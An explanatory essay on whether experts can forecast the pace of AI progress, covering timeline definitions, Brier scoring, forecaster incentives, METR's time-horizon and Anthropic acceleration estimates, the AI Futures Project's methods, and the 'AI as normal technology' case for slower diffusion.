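# Can experts forecast the pace of AI progress, and when should they hold back strong views?

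## What is being forecast and how forecasts are scored

Forecasts of AI progress are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Some experts expect AI to transform the economy and science within a few years, others expect this to take several decades, and some think the evidence does not yet support a firm view.

Forecasts of advanced AI differ widely. In spring 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave 2050 as the date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65% chance in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually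 all tasks before 2028. People in the field call such estimates *timelines*. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Someone with short timelines expects it within a few years, while someone with long timelines expects it in decades or later. Neither term implies anything about whether the results will be good.

### Four meanings of "the pace of AI"

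Forecasts differ partly because people disagree about the world and partly because they use "the pace of AI" to mean different things. It can refer to test scores, AI's ability to do whole jobs, the automation of AI research, or effects on the economy and society.

Forecasts of test scores are the easiest to check. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models, such as the difficult mathematics problems in FrontierMath. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a related measure called the *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes for 80% success. Anyone can look up such a number a year later and see who was right, but its implications for anything else are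 much less clear. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who had used time horizons to predict when AI will take over programming, concede that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to that, or whether any finite one would.

Their own target is closer to a whole job. They count AI as an "automated coder" if the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI can score well on tests and still fail this measure, as people with short timelines also say. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) by 2030, but calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities.

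Automation of AI research gets separate attention because it could create a feedback loop. If AI systems build better AI systems, each generation could arrive sooner than the last. Lifland and colleagues place the milestone at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They think this will probably happen in 2027. Benchmarks are a poor guide here as well. METR (2025) reported that experts and superforecasters (people with proven accuracy in forecasting tournaments) would learn little about the speed-up of AI research from seeing AI beat humans on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks. Many already expected AI to reach the benchmark's ceiling by 2027.

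AI that beats experts in every field is a further step beyond automated AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that evidence for automated AI research is not evidence for that further step. Many people with long timelines think the further step depends on things that faster AI research does not supply, such as data from other fields, so they could accept every measurement of accelerating AI research without changing their date for superintelligence.

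Economic and social impact is another forecasting target. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030, together with US economic growth of 2.5% a year, compared with the usual medium-run baseline of 2.0%. Even when asked to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts raised their growth forecast only to around 4%.

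Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) point out in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI may well accelerate drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. A forecaster who predicts many candidate drugs and another who predicts few new treatments in pharmacies may therefore both be correct. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* about a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045.

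A forecaster can also be right about the pace of AI progress in one sense and wrong in another, so judging a forecast requires specifying which sense is meant. In 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd predicted that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while" and that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. In October 2026, he found no large effects on GDP or employment, as he had expected (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). But the FrontierMath score had reached 94% by September.

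### Credences, dates and resolution criteria

A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A forecast of a date needs more than one credence, such as one that the event will come by 2030 and a higher one that it will come by 2040. Together these make up a *probability distribution*. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The middle half of that distribution spans 26 years, which is far too wide for a *strong view*, one that puts most of the probability on a narrow range of outcomes.

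These dates also carry a condition that is easy to lose. The Institute first asked for the probability that AGI would exist at all before 2100, and the median expert said 80%. The dates apply only if it does. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, where a careless reader would take away 50%. (The product is rough, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

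Another common mistake is to treat the most likely year as the expected one. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They later explained in a note that 2027 had been their most likely year, while their medians were somewhat later. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster gives 18% to 2027, 14% to 2028, 11% to 2029 and 9% to 2030, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is still 2027, but the running total doesn't pass 50% until 2030, and the forecaster sees an 82% chance that the event won't happen in 2027.

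A forecast can be scored only if people can tell whether the event has occurred. *Resolution criteria* are the written rules for deciding this. The Institute's panel counts an AI system as AGI if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. People could still disagree about whether a given system qualifies, so the panel decides by vote, and more than half must agree that AGI exists.

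Precise criteria can miss what people wanted to know. Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from its users, defines AGI by four conditions. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, this definition is both too strict and too loose. It demands general robotic skills, which an AI could lack while doing office jobs or helping with research. But it requires neither long stretches of independent work nor new scientific insight, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Sarma and colleagues think that criteria narrow enough to verify will tend to produce earlier dates, because narrower criteria are easier to meet.

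Of the two forecasts from 2026, the panel's sets a lower bar for ability than that of Lifland and colleagues, who require AI to beat top experts, yet the panel's date is much later. The panel does add conditions about price and a majority vote. It also answered half a year earlier, before METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Those differences might account for a few years but hardly for two decades, so most of the gap must be disagreement about the world.

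METR's estimate shows how hard it can be to tell whether a forecast came true. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. From the central figure, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had given this a chance of less than 4%, and whether it happened also has to be estimated.

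### How the Brier score works

The practice of scoring experts owes much to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. According to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going, and he wondered what "expert" could then mean. So he collected predictions that events could prove right or wrong and waited for the outcomes.

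The usual measure for such predictions is the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over many questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for the worst possible one.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 95% chance that AI will reach some milestone by a certain date, and another gives 60%. If AI reaches it, the first scores (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 and the second (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. If it does not, they score 0.95² = 0.9025 and 0.60² = 0.36. The bold forecaster gains a little when right and loses a great deal when wrong. Now suppose that the true chance was 60%. Weighting the two outcomes by 0.6 and 0.4 gives each forecaster's expected score:

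| Stated probability | Score if reached | Score if not reached | Expected score if the true chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.3625 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Someone who knows nothing and says 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens. The forecaster who said 95% was right that the milestone was more likely than not, but can still expect a score worse than 0.25.

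If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term reflects the uncertainty of the event, which no forecaster can reduce. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians therefore call the Brier score *strictly proper*. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) explains that forecasters minimise their expected score only by stating the true probability, which gives them a reason to be honest. A bold forecast of 95% has a better expected score than a forecast of 60% if the true chance is above 77.5%, halfway between the two.

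These are expected scores, and a single outcome can easily mislead, so one bold forecast about AI that turned out to be right is very little evidence of skill. If the true chance of AI reaching the milestone is 60%, the overconfident forecaster gets the better score whenever AI reaches it, which is six times out of ten. Over ten independent questions of the same kind, that forecaster still has the better total score about one time in six. Over thirty, this happens less than one time in fifty.

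Many questions also make it possible to check *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For weather forecasts, ForecastWatch describes the test as whether it rains 30% of the time when you say 30%. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Good forecasters also give high probabilities on days when it rains and low ones on days when it doesn't. A track record in AI forecasting has to come from questions that resolve often, such as next year's benchmark scores, because AGI will arrive at most once and nobody has yet been scored on predicting it.

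### Who makes the forecasts

Leaders of AI companies have seen models that the public has not. They also need investors, and people who doubted that AI would advance quickly were unlikely to get those jobs. Sarma and colleagues write that these companies make the boldest forecasts and also the largest investments, so their spending does not independently confirm the forecasts.

AI researchers in general have less to gain from promoting AI. They understand the technology, but 80,000 Hours notes that a specialist in one type of algorithm may have no special understanding of trends across the whole field. Publishing papers also doesn't train researchers to put probabilities on dates.

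Superforecasters have shown skill with probabilities, usually on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or so, but most know less about AI than AI researchers do. If they are wrong, they mainly damage their track record. Samotsvety, a group of especially successful forecasters, has studied AI closely, but its members may have done so because they already thought AI was important. Self-selection also affects platforms such as Metaculus, where users choose which questions to answer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the people who answered one survey about AI progress in 2025 tended to be junior and to have fairly short timelines. Real-money prediction markets add an incentive to be accurate, but it weakens when a bet locks up the stake for decades. If few people trade, a rich participant with an interest in AI companies can also move the price.

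Economists mostly forecast effects on output and jobs. They know how long earlier technologies took to spread, and because that knowledge is less useful if AI spreads differently, they have some reason to hope that it will not. Members of the public know their own workplaces and have their jobs at stake. They tend to forecast slower progress. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median member of the public expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The superforecasters' earlier date shows that outsiders to AI do not always have longer timelines than insiders.

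People who study AI professionally outside the companies also have interests. Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause, and their short timelines make the case for a pause urgent. Kapoor and colleagues argue that human and organisational change will govern the pace of AI's effects, and they set out this view while announcing a new research organisation devoted to studying it. These interests do not show that either group is wrong, but they are a reason to look at the groups' arguments before their conclusions.

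A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Gordon Moore's observation that computer chips were steadily improving became a timetable for the chip industry, and companies worked to keep to it because they expected their rivals to. A confident prediction of AGI by 2030 can likewise attract money and talent that make AGI arrive sooner, and the person making the prediction may intend this.

### Belief, public statement and recommendation

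Asking experts to hold back strong views about AI could mean any of three things. The experts could form no view on the question, hold a view without stating it publicly, or state a forecast without recommending what to do.

Forecasts and policy recommendations are sometimes made separately. *AI 2027* was a very public forecast, and its writers insisted that it was "not a recommendation or exhortation". Nineteen months later, three of them joined others in signing the November update, which calls it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI. Sarma and colleagues endorse no forecast of when AGI will arrive, but they make eight recommendations, arguing that governments should prepare for a range of dates.

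People can make a firm recommendation without holding a firm belief. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, said that if nobody slows down, there is a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Although he thinks this probably won't happen in that time, he wants the AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board and was speaking as a private citizen.

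Different beliefs can also support the same advice. When Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil appeared together on Patel's podcast in November 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance that an AI-driven surge would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), both thought the world needs a workable plan in either case. Conversely, two officials who accept the same forecast may act differently because they have different aims, budgets or tolerance for risk.

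Withholding a belief is the hardest of the three for others to recognise. An expert who answers "I don't know" may have a credence of 50%, a distribution spread over a century, or no credence at all, which philosophers call suspension of judgement. The first two are forecasts and can be scored if they are written down. For example, a forecast of 50% on a yes/no question gets a Brier score of 0.25, while an expert who declines to answer gets no score.

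## The case that AI will transform the world within a few years

People who expect transformative AI within a few years usually start their argument with AI research. AI models already do part of the work when companies build new models. If AI comes to do nearly all of it, they argue, companies will improve their models much faster than human researchers could, and AI that outperforms experts in most other fields will soon follow. People disagree separately about how quickly its abilities would then spread into ordinary use.

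Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project make this case in the most detail, and the leading AI companies are working towards the first part of it. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nevertheless hopes the industry slows down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown, arguing that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Such warnings can also advertise a powerful product, but they are awkward to give investors, which is some reason to think both men mean them.

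### The research feedback loop

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) breaks the work of improving a model into steps. Researchers devise a change that might help, write the code and tests to try it, run experiments, fix errors, and add the changes that worked to the next large training run. AI that helps with any of these steps lets a company try more ideas in a month. The next model then comes sooner or turns out better, and it can help with more of the steps. People in the field call this loop *recursive self-improvement*.

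Suppose a company needs 12 months to build one generation of models, and each generation makes research 25% faster. The next generation takes 9.6 months, the one after it 7.7, and so on. If this went on forever, the intervals would add up to 60 months, so the company could build any number of generations within five years. Something would stop it before then, but the example shows how much a modest speed-up can do if it compounds.

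Research also gets harder, because people find the easiest improvements first. If each generation takes 25% more work than the last, the extra work cancels the extra speed and every generation takes 12 months. If it takes 40% more work, each generation takes longer than the last. Progress accelerates only if the speed of research rises faster than its difficulty, and neither is easy to measure.

Limited computing power could also slow the loop. AI progress needs chips, data and research work, and Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI assistance directly speeds up only the research work. Even with ten times as many ideas, researchers would have to test them on the same chips. To double the overall pace, AI must therefore make the research work much more than twice as fast, which makes a large acceleration harder to achieve but more impressive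 if it happens.

Tasks that AI can't do set another limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If coding took up half of a researcher's time and AI made it eight times faster, the work as a whole would go only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. Even instantaneous coding would only double the overall speed. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, similarly argues that a large rise in code need not mean a large gain in research, though some of his colleagues disagree. OpenAI also expects its researchers to put more of their effort into the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

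### Extrapolating the time horizon

Much of the case for short timelines relies on METR's time horizon, the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated this for each model by timing people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks and having the models attempt the same tasks. The horizon for 80% success is much shorter.

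METR at first estimated that the horizon doubled every 7 months. After METR added longer tasks in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the new data, put the growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. METR published its newest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is still about 3.6 months.

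To extrapolate, a forecaster picks a target task length, counts the doublings needed to reach it and multiplies by the doubling time. Going from the 3.1 hours that METR measured in May 2026 to a working month of about 167 hours takes log₂(167 ÷ 3.1), or about 5.75, doublings. Starting from a 40-hour week, it takes about 2.1.

| Starting horizon | Months to 167 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
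|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours (May 2026, 80% success) | 21 | 23 | 40 |
| About 40 hours (November 2026) | 7 | 8 | 14 |

The 40-hour figure is probably for 50% success, METR's usual headline measure, so the lower row describes less reliable AI. AI could finish a month's work half the time in mid-2027 if the fast trend continues, but it would not do so 80% of the time until about September 2029 if the old trend returns.

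The starting point is also uncertain. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and for some of them it had estimated, not measured, how long people would need. The top of the interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, so if the horizon doubles every four months, starting from one end instead of the other shifts any projected date by more than 14 months.

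The forecast date also depends on the horizon chosen as the target. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he required for the automation of coding from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Together with some newer data, these changes moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

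The trend might also speed up or slow down. Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the last, because an AI system that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon grows from 3.1 hours to 167 in 18 months instead of 23, and becomes infinite after 40. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown instead. Companies have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward, and they can't keep this up once it accounts for a large share of their computing budget. The essay still gives a median estimate of three years to AGI.

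### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Time horizons show what models can do, but forecasters can only infer from them how much AI speeds up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed the speed-up directly. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

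METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on these results, METR estimates that progress is about twice as fast as the historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), though this estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

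METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Taking 80% of a doubling gives a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8 = 1.74), the figure Lifland and colleagues relied on. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

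The result surprised even people who already took the feedback loop seriously. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The surprise could reflect a real change or a measurement error. At the bottom of METR's range, the same arithmetic gives an AI contribution of about 1.2 (1.3^0.8 = 1.23), within Greenblatt's expected range. METR's own figure also fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

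*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the most important claims for short timelines, but the public has to take it largely on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

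There are reasons to give METR some of that trust. It took no payment, and it disclosed Anthropic's redactions and criticised them. Mowshowitz thinks the published figures are only the part of a stronger case that METR was free to make. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. The redacted evidence could therefore support a higher estimate without making it much more certain.

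### What the companies report about themselves

In September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it describes as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its AI agents were working 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. People still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents produced.

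The company followed this in November with a second *Research acceleration* report (2026). In October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. Their success varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed at 75% of inference coding tasks, which involve the software that runs finished models. Udinmwen also notes that OpenAI still calls humans central to AI development.

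Anthropic has published less task data, but its safety policy contains a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is plausibly the reason. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that a private version of the same document put the central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold.

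Early in November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. So the announcement is partly a forecast by a company with access to unusually good evidence, and does not count as a second measurement alongside METR's.

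Many of the most striking numbers come from staff estimating their own productivity, which people do badly. In an early-2025 trial covered in METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), experienced software developers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic itself says its eightfold increase in code "almost certainly" overstates the true gain in productivity.

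Lifland and colleagues reply that a constant bias doesn't distort a trend. In Anthropic's surveys, the average estimate of how much AI speeds up coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. If staff exaggerate the gain by the same proportion each time, its growth rate is still correct. This is a good reply about growth, provided that enthusiasm for AI hasn't grown as AI has improved. But it doesn't establish how large the gain is now, which a forecast also needs.

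### How the AI Futures Project reaches its dates

A simple model that Lifland and colleagues published in August shows how much the present speedup from AI affects forecasts of when coding will be fully automated. It starts from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift stood at 2, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that coding would be fully automated at an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so coding would be fully automated in May 2028.

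The same formula gives September 2027 if the present uplift is 4, the average in Anthropic's April survey. It gives May 2029 if the uplift is 1.2 and spring 2030 if it is 1.04, the top and bottom of the range in a February METR study. METR thought its figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Still, varying this one input across these estimates moves the date by more than two and a half years.

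The August forecasts covered a wide range of dates. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

On 10 November, after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues forecast a later milestone, the *superhuman AI researcher*, which a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They all now expect it in 2027. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

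They used several methods, most of which extend a recent trend:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
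| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a runaway loop | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Project's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Davidson's model assumes that improvements in software can sustain the loop without more chips, so it can't be evidence that they will. The first three methods in the table leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates would be too late if the loop works as its proponents expect. The staff estimates may be too generous, which would have the opposite effect.

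The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Most use data about Anthropic from the past year, and if that year was unusual, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason. In the final method, the full model simulates many possible futures, and the forecasters discarded every one in which AI was not speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Even Kokotajlo's version had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance, so the February date comes from a small and unusual part of a model that had just failed a test. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge the failure and looked for its causes, but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

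For all the dates, the forecasters assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although they want one. Someone who accepts their reasoning but thinks governments or companies may slow AI development should expect the milestone later.

### Do benchmarks flatter the models?

METR's figure of "twice as fast" describes progress on well-specified tasks, where a computer can often check the answer. Models are also easier to train on such tasks, because reinforcement learning works best when success is clear. Models may therefore improve fastest on the tasks that researchers can measure.

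Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. For the best models at the start of September, Naam extrapolated a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times the central estimate of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI.

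Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation, because Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the 3.1-hour horizon that METR measured in May had doubled in four months, it would have reached about 6 hours by September, which is still 30 times as long as 12 minutes.

Real work may also include requests that nobody could complete, whereas benchmark tasks have solutions. If 15% of requests are impossible, a model must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which greatly shortens its measured horizon. Naam considers this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, and neither explanation would account for that slower growth. Proponents of short timelines can point out that OpenAI's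 success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks has doubled since March.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no index of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. Suppose that three models, released a year apart, score 100, 110 and 130. The pace of progress appears to have doubled in the second year. Another index could rank the models in the same order but score them 100, 110 and 120, which would show no acceleration. Measures such as hours of labour saved avoid this problem, but companies often rely on estimates from their staff to get them.

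Tests of judgement give the clearest reason for caution. Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two of them lead Epoch's own capabilities index. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a normal part of AI research, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

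These results are hard to reconcile with the earliest of the November dates. In the typical run of the AI Futures Project's model that leads to February 2027, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. But METR tested publicly available models, and Anthropic's internal models may be considerably better. Designing evaluations may also be unusually hard for AI. Naam wants Anthropic to publish the kind of task data that OpenAI has released, which would let outsiders check whether its faster progress extends to the parts of research that require judgement.

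## The case that the transformation will take decades

Most people who expect the transformation to take decades accept that AI is improving quickly. They think the slow part begins after a company has built a capable model, when other people have to turn it into products, learn to use them, and change how firms, hospitals and governments work. On this view, faster AI research would shorten only the time it takes to build the model.

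Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to have effects on that scale, arriving over decades.

### Four stages at four speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. *Invention* produces new AI methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns them into products. *Adoption* happens when people and firms decide to use those products. *Diffusion*, in their narrow sense, covers the changes to organisations, laws and habits that let people and firms benefit from the products. Narayanan uses software as an example in his slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. The language model is the invention and an AI code editor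 is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and full adaptation might mean software tailored to each user.

A delay at any stage holds up the final result, so the slowest stage largely sets the pace. Earlier stages also depend on later ones, because developers learn what to fix by watching people use their products. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* illustrates this by comparing AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because they had to practice on real roads, where mistakes could kill people.

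AI adoption looks much higher when measured by users than by hours. The essay cites a study that found 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, twice the share that had used personal computers three years after their launch. But AI was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, from which the study estimated a productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875%. This estimate assumes that an hour of work with AI produces about 25% more than an hour without it. Even a large gain per hour adds little to total output when people use AI for so few hours.

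Those figures are more than two years old, but heavy use was still uncommon in 2026. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was growing rapidly but most firms used AI lightly or not at all. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens, a critic of the essay, objects that surveys of adults miss much of the use inside businesses. She also thinks personal computers are the wrong comparison, since smartphones and social media spread in years rather than decades. This is a fair objection to treating "decades" as a rule for all technologies, but it is less persuasive for AI in hospitals or courts, where the user has to answer for mistakes.

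### An example from medicine

Drug development shows how one slow stage can limit the benefit of speeding up another. Suppose finding a promising drug takes four years, and testing and approval take another eight. If AI cuts the four years to four months, patients get the drug after eight years and four months instead of twelve. Making discovery ten times faster again would save less than four more months, because nearly all the remaining time is spent giving the drug to people and observing the effects.

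AI could still produce more cures without shortening trials. If one candidate in ten passes its trials today and AI raises that to one in five, the same number of trials yields twice as many drugs, but the first of them still takes more than eight years to arrive. The eight years also depend partly on policy. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and whether regulators could work differently.

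Hospitals also have reasons to adopt software slowly. The 2025 essay describes a tool that the health-records company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

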